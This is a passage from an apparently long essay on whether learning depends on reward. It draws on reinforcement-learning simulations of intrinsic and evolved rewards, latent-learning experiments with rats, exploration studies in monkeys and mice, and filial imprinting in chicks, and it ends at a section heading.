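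*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues on the same framework, describes the behaviour in more detail. The creature with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes, since an open box takes about ten steps to close and the walk is usually shorter. The creature with the fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box. Some other rewards made creatures keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those creatures often failed to eat what was inside.

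The first half of this creature's life shows why a removal test cannot rule out intrinsic reward. The experimenters had taken away every payoff, and the creature still learned where the boxes were and how to open them. Its learning was literally based on reward throughout, because the reward is a number that the Q-learning rule uses. But an observer who did not know how the creature worked inside might have concluded that it did not need reward.

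### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

A creature can do better at eating when it is rewarded for something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the learner's limits. A creature with a perfect memory, an accurate model of the world and the ability to plan indefinitely far ahead would gain nothing from a reward for curiosity, because it would already explore exactly as much as its future meals justified. Real learners fall short of this, and a suitable reward can partly compensate.

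They tested this in a small world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the creature eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors. In one experiment the creature could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, a reward for eating gave it no guidance. Sorg and colleagues let the reward include a bonus for actions the creature had not taken recently in the same place:

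bonus = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since it last took that action there. The bonus is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. With the weight of the bonus chosen by search, the creature explored the corridors systematically. At some planning depths it did as well as or better than a creature that could plan two steps further but had only the reward for eating. The bonus made no difference to a creature that could not plan at all, or to one that could plan the eight steps needed to reach any worm.

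The effect was much larger when the creature could see the worm only from the same square and could not remember which corridors it had already checked. Singh and colleagues report that, over lives of 10,000 steps, a creature with the best reward ate an average of 408.7 worms, one that moved at random ate 60.5, and one with the reward for eating ate 1.09. The creature with the reward for eating did worse than the random one because its model of the world predicted food in places where it had found food before, and it got stuck there.

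Sorg and colleagues also tried a creature that kept track of which corridors it had checked and used this in its planning. It ate about 0.115 worms per step, against 0.075 for the forgetful creature with the best reward, so better memory helped more here than a better reward. In their simulation of a two-link arm that had to swing its tip above a line, however, adding a reward for height often helped more than giving the learner a finer representation of the arm's position. Reward is therefore one of several ways to compensate for a learner's weakness, and sometimes not the best.

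These rewards differ from the shaping rewards in the last section, which leave the best behaviour unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that adding shaping rewards is equivalent to giving the learner different starting estimates, whose influence disappears as it learns. A temporary influence could have faded before the boxes contained any food, and it would not be enough for the creature that forgets which corridors it has searched, because that creature needs to keep exploring all its life.

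### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In the experiments so far, a computer program scored each reward function and picked the best. Natural selection has no such judge. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, did without one by simulating a population in which creatures gain energy by eating and lose it by living and moving. Those with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each creature's reward at a given step is

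reward = w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (strength of movement)

Each child inherited the weights w₁ and w₂ from its single parent with small random changes, and learned from the resulting reward for the rest of its life. The weights started near 0, and the simulations ran for 300 to 400 generations.

In all five runs of the basic version, the weight for food evolved to be almost always positive, and usually above 4 on a scale that went up to 10. The weight for movement varied between runs. In three it became slightly negative, which saves energy, much as fatigue does. In the other two it became strongly positive, so these creatures found activity rewarding even though it used up energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this helps newborns, which have to move around before they have ever eaten. They also set energy use fairly low, which may have helped the positive weights evolve. When they doubled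 the energy that movement used, all ten test populations died out.

Rewards evolved much less where food was easy to find. In a smaller world with more food per unit area, creatures lived far longer and the weight for food seldom became large, presumably because creatures survived whether or not they learned well. When the food moved periodically from corner to corner, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. The rewards that evolve therefore depend on how hard the environment is and how it changes, as the optimal-reward framework would predict.

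These results support the reply to Sloman because selection produced useful rewards without a designer specifying a target for them. But every newborn starts with a randomly initialised neural network for choosing its actions, and all creatures use the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward weights are the only behavioural trait that parents pass on, so a lineage could not evolve an inborn habit of searching or a mechanism for copying its neighbours, even if that would have worked better.

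Later engineering work has mostly made the rewards more elaborate. *Habitats* (2026) evolves whole reward programs, which can keep a memory of earlier steps, but only these programs vary, and the procedure that trains the creatures stays fixed. *R^2E* (2026) instructs a language model to combine the two best reward functions so far into a new one, treating them like parental genes. By contrast, *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes setting the reward by hand to follow the survival of an agent's genes. One version gives +1 for each related genotype still alive, multiplied by its similarity to the agent's own. A simulation can supply that number at every step, which no animal's brain could do. Even then, a reward so close to fitness may not be the most useful one for learners with limited time and foresight.

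### Barto's case for intrinsic reward

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues more broadly that curiosity and play can be understood through reward. He explains that the reward in reinforcement learning can come from inside the animal, although many people assume it must come from outside because it arrives through a separate input. The agent in this theory is only part of the animal, and the process that computes its reward can draw on memories, beliefs and expectations as easily as on the taste of food, so the mathematics allows surprise to be rewarding.

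He also argues that curiosity is a primary reward, one that evolution built in. The psychologist Clark Hull had earlier proposed that animals value exploration only because it has previously led to food or relief from some other bodily need. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had much experience of this kind. And a learned reward normally loses its power unless the animal keeps encountering it together with the original one, whereas the opportunity to explore stays attractive. This is good evidence against Hull but weaker evidence against Sloman, because an inborn mechanism that produced exploratory motives directly would also work from birth and would not wear off for lack of food.

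Barto's other main argument is that evolution could make animals learn from exploration with only a small change. An animal that learns from food and pain already has the machinery for reward-based learning, so evolution only has to add another source of reward. He calls this "a parsimonious way" of ensuring that animals acquire useful knowledge and skills, particularly what the psychologist Robert White called competence, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. The argument has some force for mammals, which certainly learn from reward. However, an animal that can already perceive events and plan would also need only a modest addition to become something like Sloman's machine, and nobody has established which addition is smaller.

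Barto also thinks that a reward maximiser can always look for something better, while an error-correcting learner has nothing left to do once its predictions match what happens. This is true of an error-correcting learner that only receives examples, but not of Sloman's machine, which corrects its records but also keeps forming new motives and so keeps acting.

Barto accepts that innate mechanisms can trigger fixed patterns of behaviour, that built-in behaviours matter for motivation and that some theories of intrinsic motivation are not based on reinforcement learning. If the reward learner is only one component of an animal, other components may learn in other ways, which would make Sloman's weaker claim compatible with Barto's view. They still disagree about how much of the important learning depends on reward.

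### What a fair comparison would search over

The simulations show that reward-based learning can produce practice and exploration long before they are useful. That removes one reason for thinking that such behaviour must come from an architecture-based mechanism. The simulations do not show that evolution would favour a reward over such a mechanism, because they did not include that alternative. Singh and colleagues define the agent as one that uses a reward function to find good behaviour, and then search only for the best reward function.

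A creature in the world of boxes could act without any reward. It could record where the walls and boxes are, form a motive to open any closed box it knows about, and eat whenever food is within reach. Such a creature would open boxes throughout the first half of its life and would be ready when the food arrived. It might do as well as the creature with the best reward, or better, because it would not have to learn which action opens a box.

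The rival would be less adaptable in some respects. If one of the boxes started giving painful shocks, a creature whose reward included pain would learn to leave it alone, while the rival would keep opening it unless some other mechanism stopped it. Reward also puts different needs on a common scale, which helps a creature decide between eating and drinking. But evolution has to get that scale right, and in the world with food and water, only a narrow range of penalties for thirst did better than ignoring thirst.

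A fair comparison would let the whole learner evolve. The search would cover reward functions, including one that is always zero, learning rules that use no reward, mechanisms that generate motives, inborn behaviours, and mixtures of these. All the creatures would face the same environments and the same measure of fitness. That measure would penalize energy use and complexity, since otherwise the creature with the most parts would tend to win. Afterwards the experimenter could disable the reward in the most successful creatures and see how much they still learned. The answer would probably vary with the environment, so the search would have to include both stable worlds and ones that change within a creature's lifetime.

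Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, suggest another candidate by drawing on novelty search as a model of adaptation that does not depend on maximising reward. Novelty search keeps new possibilities because they differ from earlier ones, not because they score well on a task. Inside a single creature, it would be reward-free only if no score from earlier attempts affected what the creature did next, as is true of the copying mechanism that always skips filled entries.

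Sorg and colleagues come closest to a wider search in theory. They consider a designer who can choose the other parts of the agent as well as its reward, and at the extreme can choose any way of turning an agent's history into actions, including agents with no internal reward. They conjecture that rewards that differ from the designer's own goal help less as the range of available agents grows, and give no advantage at that extreme. This suggests that searching over rewards alone exaggerates their importance, because when nothing else about the learner can change, the reward has to compensate for all the learner's weaknesses. It does not mean that agents without reward would do better.

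## Rats, monkeys and mice that learn without payment

In the simulations, only reward could evolve. A real animal has whatever learning mechanisms evolution has given it, so an experimenter can remove the rewards and see what it still learns. Psychologists began doing this with rats in the 1920s, when influential theories implied that a rat would learn little without a reward.

### Rats that explored before there was food

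Stimulus-response theories treated learning as the strengthening of connections between what an animal senses and what it does. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Under Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a connection grows stronger when the response leads to something satisfying. If so, a hungry rat that never finds food in a maze should learn little about the way through it.

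In 1929, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett tested whether learning depends on reward by letting rats run through a maze several times before he put any food at the end. In the doctoral thesis *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Jensen (1957) credits Blodgett with the term "latent learning", meaning learning that does not yet show in an animal's behavior.

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known version in 1930. At each junction in their maze, one arm led towards a goal box and the other was a dead end. Each rat ran once a day. One group always found food in the goal box, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group performed as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to the caption to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. A teaching page, *Psych in real life latent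 learning*, illustrates the change as a drop from about 16 wrong turns to about 5, but these figures don't come from Tolman and Honzik's own table.

The main evidence that the rats had learned earlier is how quickly they improved. In the example of the robot and its charger, value spread back only one step per run. A rat that learned this way would know after one meal only that the last stretch before the food was good, and would still be guessing at the earlier junctions. Some reward learners keep a fading record of recent choices and can credit all of them at once, but they would also credit the rat's wrong turns on the same run. Ormrod (2008) presents the result as casting doubt on the law of effect.

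### Whether something else rewarded the rats

Tolman and Honzik had removed the food but not every possible reward. A rat that reached the end of the maze got out of it, which may be rewarding to an animal that dislikes confinement. Release was central to Edwin Guthrie's theory, which treated a reward as merely something that removes an animal from a situation. Jensen infers that unfed rats should then do as well as fed ones, and objects that they do not, since performance changes markedly once food appears. This is evidence against release as a complete explanation, but the unfed rats may still have learned something from release as a weak reward.

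The unfed rats were improving before any food arrived. Jensen cites Reynolds's repetition of Blodgett's experiment, in which the learning showed in performance, and reports that rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl built a stimulus-response explanation on this early improvement. They proposed that the unfed rat forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct turn than of entering the blind alley, and that finding food then attaches a food drive to the maze, which multiplies the strength of every habit. Suppose the habits have strengths of 6 for the correct turn and 5 for the blind alley. With a drive of 1 the difference between them is 1, and with a drive of 4 it is 24 − 20 = 4, so errors fall abruptly although the habits have not changed. This explains the sudden drop without assuming that the rats learned a map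 of the maze, but the rats still acquired the initial difference between the habits without food.

Jensen thought the advantage rats gain from exploring a maze without food came from the blind alleys. He was testing the theory that an animal briefly stuck in a blind alley tires of what it senses there and tends to avoid the place afterwards. He let hungry rats explore a six-junction maze without food for six hours over two days, while a control group spent the same time in a small practice maze. When he then put food in the larger maze and gave all 21 rats sixteen test runs, the explorers did better. In a second experiment, he closed off the blind alleys during exploration so that the rats could walk only the correct path, and exploration gave them no advantage. Exploration also gave no advantage in a third experiment, where the maze had many possible routes and no blind alleys.

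These results count against the idea that the rats formed a detailed map, since rats that had walked only the correct path should have known it well. But a lack of difference between small groups is weak evidence, and the rats may have entered the blind alleys when they opened because they were new. Jensen's positive result is also open to question, because all of his rats had found food in the practice maze on two earlier days. The explorers were hungry and had some reason to expect food, so a prediction of reward could have guided their behavior.

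Jensen reports that most experiments with unrewarded runs or free exploration found that the experience helped. Results were much less consistent when the reward was present from the start but the animal did not want it, as when a thirsty rat passes food in a maze and is later tested when hungry. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, lists as one of their persistent errors the claim that latent-learning experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. That criticism is fair for the early work, because none of those experiments could rule out every reward or observe what was happening inside the rat.

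Another of Tolman's famous results has been harder to replicate. In the sunburst maze, rats that had learned a roundabout route to food seemed to choose a direct shortcut when given a new set of paths. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a January 2026 meta-analysis of 46 experiments from 12 studies, finds that only a few repeated the main effect. It concludes that this experiment is poor evidence for shortcuts based on a map, but does not challenge the wider case for maps. Latent learning requires less of the rat, which only has to know which turn leads where.

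### Monkeys with puzzles

Solving a puzzle in a monkey's own cage does not let the monkey out, so release cannot be the reward. In a two-week experiment published in 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave eight rhesus monkeys such a puzzle. They attributed the learning to a manipulation drive. According to Zviran's *Monkeys Driven by Non-Biological Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, they concluded that performing the task provided an intrinsic reward. A photograph from Harlow's laboratory, in Macmillan's *Seeking Stimulation*, shows young monkeys trying to open a complicated lock with no incentive.

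If the only evidence for a manipulation drive is that monkeys manipulate things, the drive explains little, just as a "sleep-inducing power" explains little about why opium makes people sleep. It would explain more if it behaved like hunger, growing when the monkey has had nothing to handle and fading after a long session with a lock.

In 1959, Robert White used such findings to argue against the theory that all behaviour serves to reduce bodily drives. Hunger comes from a physical deficit and ends with eating, but exploration and play have no obvious deficit behind them and no particular act that satisfies them. White proposed instead that animals and people have a motive for competence, which they satisfy when they feel they are having an effect on the world.

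White's proposal does not rely on food or comfort, but it does not settle the dispute between Sloman and the reward theorists. If the feeling of having an effect makes the monkey more likely to repeat whatever produced it, the feeling is an intrinsic reward, which is how Barto understood competence. But monkeys could also become competent through a mechanism that produced the motive "get this apart" whenever they saw something with moving pieces. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a monkey two locks, one that it can gradually master and another that moves but never opens. A monkey that learns from its own progress should come to prefer the lock it can master, whereas a monkey with a simple mechanism that produces the motive on sight would keep returning to both.

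### Learning the map first and the values later

Modern reinforcement learning explains latent learning better than older theories do. A learner can store what follows what and use reward only when it has to choose. This is called model-based learning because the learner plans with a model of its surroundings.

In this example, a rat runs a maze with four places. From the entrance, A, a left turn leads to B, a blind alley, and a right turn leads to C, which leads only to D, the goal box. The run ends at B or D. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5, as in the charger example. For ten days the rat tries both turns and finds nothing. On day 11 it turns right and finds food worth 10 in D.

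A learner that stores only values learns nothing in the first ten days, because every prediction error is 0. On day 11 the step into D produces an error of 10, so the value of C rises to 5. The rat has already left A by then, so the two turns at A still have a value of 0, and on day 12 the rat chooses between them at random.

The model-based learner has spent the ten days recording that left leads to B, right to C, and C to D. When it finds the food, it needs to add only one fact. On day 12 it works out that turning right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning left is worth 0, so it turns right.

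Planning step by step is slow in a large maze, and a successor representation avoids most of the work. It stores, for each choice, how many visits to each place the learner can expect afterwards. A visit at the next step counts as 1, a visit one step later as 0.9, and so on. After enough exploration, the entries for the two turns at A are:

| Turn at A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D |
|---|---|---|---|
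| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

To value a turn, the learner multiplies each entry by the reward at that place and adds the results. With a reward of 10 at D and nothing elsewhere, the left turn is worth 0 and the right turn is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same answer as before. The two methods differ when the maze changes. If somebody puts the rat in C and it finds the way to D blocked, the model-based learner can change one record and see at once that turning right at A is now useless. The successor learner still has 0.9 in its table for that turn, and must turn right at A again before the entry starts to fall.

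The successor learner fills its table using the same prediction-error formula as reward-based learning, with a visit to D in place of the reward. After the first run to the right, the expected number of visits to D from C rises from 0 to 0.5. After the second, the entry for D under "right" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Because the formula is the same, these values are a tenth of the 5 and 2.25 that the robot learned on its first two runs.

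The learner counts visits to the blind alley in the same way as visits to the goal box, and the counts don't make any place better than another, so calling each visit a reward would only give it another name.

This account fits Tolman and Honzik's third group very well, but it implies that the rats learned the layout of the maze by a rule that contains no reward. That is all Sloman's weaker claim requires of learning. Reward still determines what the rat does with its knowledge, and it may also have determined what the rat could learn. A reward for novelty could have led the rat to explore both arms, and a rat that never turns right cannot learn what is there. The dispute then becomes whether animals explore because exploring is rewarding.

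### Mice in a labyrinth

Exploration is easier to study when nobody interferes with the animal. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze of tunnels and left the mouse alone for seven hours. Each path through the maze branched six times, giving 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end had a port that gave a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had food and water in the cage and got no reward in the maze. The researchers excluded one of these because it hardly entered the maze.

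All the thirsty mice found the water within about half an hour. After about ten drinks, they often took the shortest route from the entrance, which requires six correct choices among three options each. Late in the night, about three quarters of their trips to the water were perfect. At least five of the ten mice improved suddenly in some part of their performance, and the improvement did not always coincide with a change in how often they drank. One mouse found the water port after 75 seconds in the maze, began collecting water five times as often at 1,380 seconds, and only at 2,070 seconds began taking long, direct routes to it from other parts of the maze. A learning rule that makes a small adjustment after each drink does not predict such jumps.

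The mice that got no water reward explored almost as much as the thirsty mice, spending 44% of the night in the maze compared with 47%, and they searched it equally well. To measure this, Rosenberg and colleagues divided 32 by the number of visits to dead ends, including repeats, that a mouse needed to see 32 different ones. A perfect searcher would score 1 and a mouse that turned at random would score 0.23. The thirsty mice averaged 0.385 and the others 0.384. The thirsty mice also went on exploring after 90% of their drinks, although they could have waited at the port.

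Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the mice get some intrinsic reward from patrolling, but their data fit poorly with the idea that curiosity works like hunger. If it did, a mouse should be least curious just after exploring. Instead, mice were most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to the cage, and the rate fell by a factor of four over the next minute. The researchers suggest that the mouse may only be checking that its way home is still there, or that the cage seems dullest just after the maze.

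They also found that a few simple habits account for most of the search. Mice tend to keep going forward at a junction, to alternate left and right turns, and to leave a straight corridor when a side branch appears. A simulated mouse with only these biases, remembering only its last move, reached about 87% of the real animals' efficiency. The biases were nearly identical in all 19 mice, with or without water, and Rosenberg and colleagues think they may be innate. This is close to what Sloman had in mind. But the biases do not explain why the mouse enters the maze at all, and an animal that enjoys exploring could in principle have them too.

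The experiment also did not show that the unrewarded mice had learned a map. They never had to find anything, and Rosenberg and colleagues say that a map might become visible only when the animals have a concrete task. The best sign of unrewarded learning is how the mice returned to the entrance. With few exceptions, they made their first direct return from a dead end at the deepest level, mostly without retracing their route in. Release or safety may have been a reward here too.

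*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* gives clearer evidence that mice learn escape routes before they need them. Mice exploring a new arena learned which route to the shelter was shortest before they had experienced any threat. When a threat came, they used that knowledge and did not have to try each route first while escaping.

Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, put mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth that the experimenters could rearrange. The mice solved a complex route after a few rewards, and computer models of their behaviour suggest that they did much of the learning before the first reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could do the same, though they explored less efficiently and took longer. This is surprising because textbooks usually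 place an animal's map in the hippocampus. The work is a preprint from September 2026, and its claim that the mice learned before any reward depends on how well the models describe their behaviour.

### Changes in the visual cortex with and without water

Brain recordings can show that an animal has learned something even when it has no reason to act on it. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) did this with 19 mice. Each recording included between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons across the primary visual cortex and the higher visual areas around it.

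The mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors whose walls showed natural textures, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. The task group could get water in only one corridor, and after about two weeks these mice licked in anticipation only there. A second group, which was not thirsty, ran through the same corridors for a similar time but received no water. A third group also received no water and saw only striped gratings.

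For each neuron, Zhong and colleagues calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂)/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much that activity varies. A neuron that averages 1.3 in one corridor and 1.0 in the other, with a variation of 1 in both, has a d′ of 0.3, the threshold used for calling a neuron selective.

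After learning, many more neurons in the medial higher visual areas were selective in both the unrewarded mice and the task mice. This did not happen in the mice that saw gratings, so time spent running in virtual corridors was not enough to produce it. The overall share of selective neurons in the primary visual cortex hardly changed. When the researchers added a second leaf pattern, the medial areas also came to distinguish it from the first in both groups, although the difference mattered only to the task mice, which received water with the first pattern but not the second.

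Reward did have an effect in the anterior higher visual areas of the task mice, where the researchers found neurons whose activity built up in the rewarded corridor and dropped when the water came. These neurons were more active when a mouse licked at the second leaf pattern than when it did not, and their activity faded once the mouse had learned that this pattern brought no water. The researchers found no comparable group of neurons in the unrewarded mice. The visual cortex therefore seems to support one kind of learning that happens with or without water and another that depends on it.

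To test whether the unrewarded learning was useful, Zhong and colleagues trained 23 more mice on a simpler version of the task. Eleven had first spent ten days running past the same natural textures without reward, seven had spent ten days running past gratings, and five had no such experience. The mice that had seen the textures learned faster, though all three groups could tell the corridors apart well by the fifth day. Engineers use a similar effect when they pretrain a language model before training it on a specific task.

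The behavioural result is weaker than the neural one. Mice that had seen the textures clearly outperformed mice with no pretraining on the first two days. Their advantage over mice that had seen gratings was significant on only one of five days (p = 0.035), and Zhong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Only the comparison with gratings tests whether the particular images mattered, because both groups were used to the virtual corridors. The change in the medial areas of the unrewarded mice (p ≈ 0.0003) would remain significant after such a correction, although it comes from only nine animals.

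The experiment removed external reward but did not rule out intrinsic reward. Running or seeing something new might have released dopamine in the mice's brains, and the experimenters did not block it. But intrinsic reward could not have influenced which images the mice saw, because the corridors came in random order and moved at a fixed speed whenever a mouse ran fast enough. A general reward for running also does not explain why the neurons learned to distinguish these particular textures. Explaining that requires a learning rule that depends on the images themselves, even if the rule works only when some reward signal is present.

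Computer models make such a rule plausible. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compared artificial networks with recordings from mice and found that the networks that matched the recordings most closely had learned to tell unlabeled images apart. A network can resemble the cortex without learning the way the cortex does, so this evidence is only indirect.

No one seems to have directly replicated the study by Zhong and colleagues yet. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, from October 2026, analyses a separate set of recordings from six visual areas in 54 trained mice and reports that the visual cortex encodes reward. This is evidence about which signals reach these areas, but it does not show that the reward signal caused the learning.

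A study from January 2026, *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, shows more directly what reward can change. Three groups of mice, 17 in all, were trained on the same sequence of images but with different rules for earning a reward. Attention signals in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, depended on whether a mouse had learned that the images mattered. So mice can learn to tell two patterns apart without reward, but which pattern they attend to may still depend on which one has led to a reward.

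## Chicks that learn whom to follow

The mice in the last section learned about places and images for which they had no immediate use. A newly hatched chick depends on staying close to its mother, so it urgently needs to know what she looks like. If a plastic cylinder takes her place, the chick learns what the cylinder looks like, even though it gives the chick nothing.

Chicks, ducklings and other birds that can walk soon after hatching will approach almost any conspicuous object, especially one that moves. After some time with it, they stay near it, give distress calls when it disappears and avoid unfamiliar objects. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) defines filial imprinting as the process that limits a young animal's social behaviour to a particular object or class of objects. A duckling has imprinted on an object only if it prefers that object to another, so following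 alone is not enough to show imprinting.

In a typical experiment, chicks hatch in the dark and, at about a day old, spend an hour or two in front of a rotating, brightly lit red box. Later they choose between the red box and another object, such as a blue cylinder. The preference score is the percentage of their approach directed at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that 15 minutes with such an object can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour produces about the same score, but the preference is less weakened by time with a different object the next day.

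### What chicks prefer before they learn

Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* that newly hatched chicks spontaneously approach things that are red and large. Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn discovered a more specific preference in the 1980s.

Researchers kept chicks in darkness except during tests, and put them in running wheels for two hours when they were about a day old. Two hours later, the chicks had no significant preference between a stuffed jungle fowl and a red box. A day later they preferred the fowl, although they had not seen one during rearing. In a related experiment, some chicks first spent time with the box and others with the fowl. Both groups shifted towards the fowl over the following day, while the effect of what they had seen stayed about the same size. The inborn and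 learned preferences therefore seemed to add together.

Chicks have an inborn but very imprecise preference for a head and neck. They liked a jumbled fowl as much as an intact one if its parts were still recognisable, and did not prefer a stuffed hen to a stuffed polecat, a predator. The preference probably serves to direct chicks towards an animal, whose individual appearance they then learn.

The two processes also depend on different parts of the brain. Damage to a small forebrain region now called the IMM, on both sides of the brain, prevents chicks from learning to prefer a particular object but leaves their preference for heads and necks intact. The drug valproic acid has the opposite effect. In *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks*, chicks exposed to the drug before hatching had weaker inborn preferences but imprinted on artificial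 objects about as well as untreated chicks.

Sloman's claim is about learning, so a chick's inborn preferences can't test it. A chick that approaches its mother because she has a head and neck has learned nothing about her. Only a learned preference, such as for one hen over another or for a red box over a blue cylinder, can show whether learning needs reward.

### When imprinting ends

Konrad Lorenz, who made imprinting famous in the 1930s, thought it happened only in a brief critical period and was irreversible. Eckhard Hess later reported that ducklings' responses to a new object peaked about 15 hours after hatching and had almost vanished by 30 hours. But others got chicks to start following an object as late as ten days after hatching, so most researchers now prefer the looser term "sensitive period".

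Imprinting seems to largely end the sensitive period by itself. Once a chick is attached to one object, it avoids others, so it has little chance to learn about them. If an experimenter replaces a coloured ball in the chick's cage with one of another colour, the chick usually comes to prefer the new ball after three days. The earlier memory survives, and the first preference can return after a few days of isolation. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, concludes that the capacity to learn may outlast the sensitive period. An older chick that ignores a new object may be avoiding it rather than unable to learn about it.

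### Imprinting without food or warmth

Imprinting still occurs when the usual rewards are removed. In the 1950s, Ramsay and Hess imprinted ducklings on papier-mâché mallards that waddled on off-centre wheels and played recorded sounds. They gave the ducklings no food or water until all training and testing were over. One of the decoys had a heating element, so the study rules out food as a reward more clearly than warmth. Later laboratory studies have generally used objects that provide neither and that the chick has little chance to touch.

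Following can also persist when it is unpleasant. Early observers described ducklings that kept following older ducklings of another species, although the older birds harassed and nipped them. This is weaker evidence, because following is not the same as a learned preference. Hess proposed a "law of effort", which linked the strength of imprinting to the effort a bird put into following. Bateson and Jaeckel found a correlation between the two in chicks, but Bolhuis reports that they thought it too weak to support such a law.

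Chicks can use what they learn from imprinting in other tasks. Chicks that had imprinted on an object later learned more quickly to tell it from a new one when the correct choice earned food, even when the correct choice was the new object. Like the rats that explored a maze before it contained food, the chicks had learned something that later helped them earn a reward.

### Pedals that bring an object into view

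The sight of the object may still be an intrinsic reward, and there is good evidence that it is. In 1968, Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese gave chicks two pedals, one of which brought a conspicuous moving object into view. The chicks learned to step on that pedal, although they had never seen the object before the experiment.

The object therefore seems to have been rewarding before the chicks had learned to recognise it. But each correct step also showed the chick the object, so the chick could have imprinted during the session and only then started working to see it. Johnson and Horn largely ruled this out by damaging the IMM on both sides in another group of chicks. These chicks were severely impaired at imprinting but learned normally to work for the sight of the object, so they did not need to recognise it as familiar to find it rewarding.

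The result also shows that finding an object rewarding is not enough for imprinting. The damaged chicks could still use whatever reward the object provides to learn an action, but they did not form a lasting preference for that object over another. Learning how to bring a red box into view therefore depends on at least partly different mechanisms from learning to recognise it.

Bolhuis and Johnson tested whether chicks imprint better on an object when their own actions make it appear. They let one group of chicks control when the object appeared and showed it to a second group on the same schedule, whatever those chicks did. Both groups imprinted equally well, so imprinting does not depend on the object being a reward for something the chick has just done. However, both groups saw the object equally often, so if seeing it is pleasant, that pleasure could still have driven the learning in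 both.

Learning also changes which sights a chick finds rewarding, although some are rewarding before it has learned anything. Jackson and Bateson showed chicks a flashing red or yellow light and then let them press a pedal to change its colour. After 15 minutes with the first colour, the chicks worked to see the new one. After an hour, they no longer did. McCabe suggests that this early taste for slight novelty leads a chick to look at its mother from several angles before it comes to prefer what is familiar.

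### Hoffman's reinforcement theory

Howard Hoffman turned this kind of evidence into a general theory, which he and Alan Ratner presented in *A reinforcement model of imprinting* (1973). In this theory, some feature of the object, usually its movement, comforts the duckling from the start. Its colour and shape have no such effect at first, but they gradually become comforting because they always appear together with the movement. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sight of food they had eaten before through the same process. In *Imprinting*, Hoffman attributes the comfort to endorphins, the brain's own opiates, and compares the bond to an addiction. According to his theory, the sensitive period ends when the duckling begins to fear unfamiliar things.

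Hoffman and Ratner found that ducklings initially stopped giving distress calls when an object moved but not when it stood still. After enough exposure to the moving object, the sight of it standing still also calmed them, as the theory predicts. If this comfort steers the duckling's learning, imprinting is learning from an intrinsic reward.

The theory does not easily explain why chicks also imprint on objects that never move. Hoffman later allowed that shape or texture could provide the initial comfort, which avoids the problem but makes the theory harder to test. In ordinary conditioning, an experimenter can present the signal without the reward and see whether the response fades. If the entire object is comforting from the start, the experimenter cannot show it to the duckling without also giving the reward.

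One test is still possible. In learning from prediction errors, an animal learns nothing new about a reward that it already fully expects. Suppose that the sight of a companion is worth 10 and that a chick has already learned to expect all 10 from a yellow cylinder. If a blue cylinder then appears beside the yellow one, and the total comfort is still 10, the prediction error is

δ = 10 − (10 + 0) = 0

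and the chick should learn nothing about the blue one. A chick that had previously lived with red cylinders would expect nothing from either yellow or blue, so its error would be 10 and it would learn about both.

De Vos and Bolhuis ran nearly this experiment. They kept chicks with two yellow or two red cylinders for six days, then gave all of them one yellow and one blue cylinder for a week. As the theory predicts, the chicks that already knew yellow became less attached to blue than the chicks raised with red. But they also still had a familiar cylinder, while the others had lost theirs, so they may have had less reason to approach a new one. A related prediction, that an object's attractive colour would compete with its shape for learning, was less well supported. Chicks learned more about the shape of a red object than about that of a yellow one, perhaps because they paid more attention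 to the red one.

### Disabling the chick's reward system

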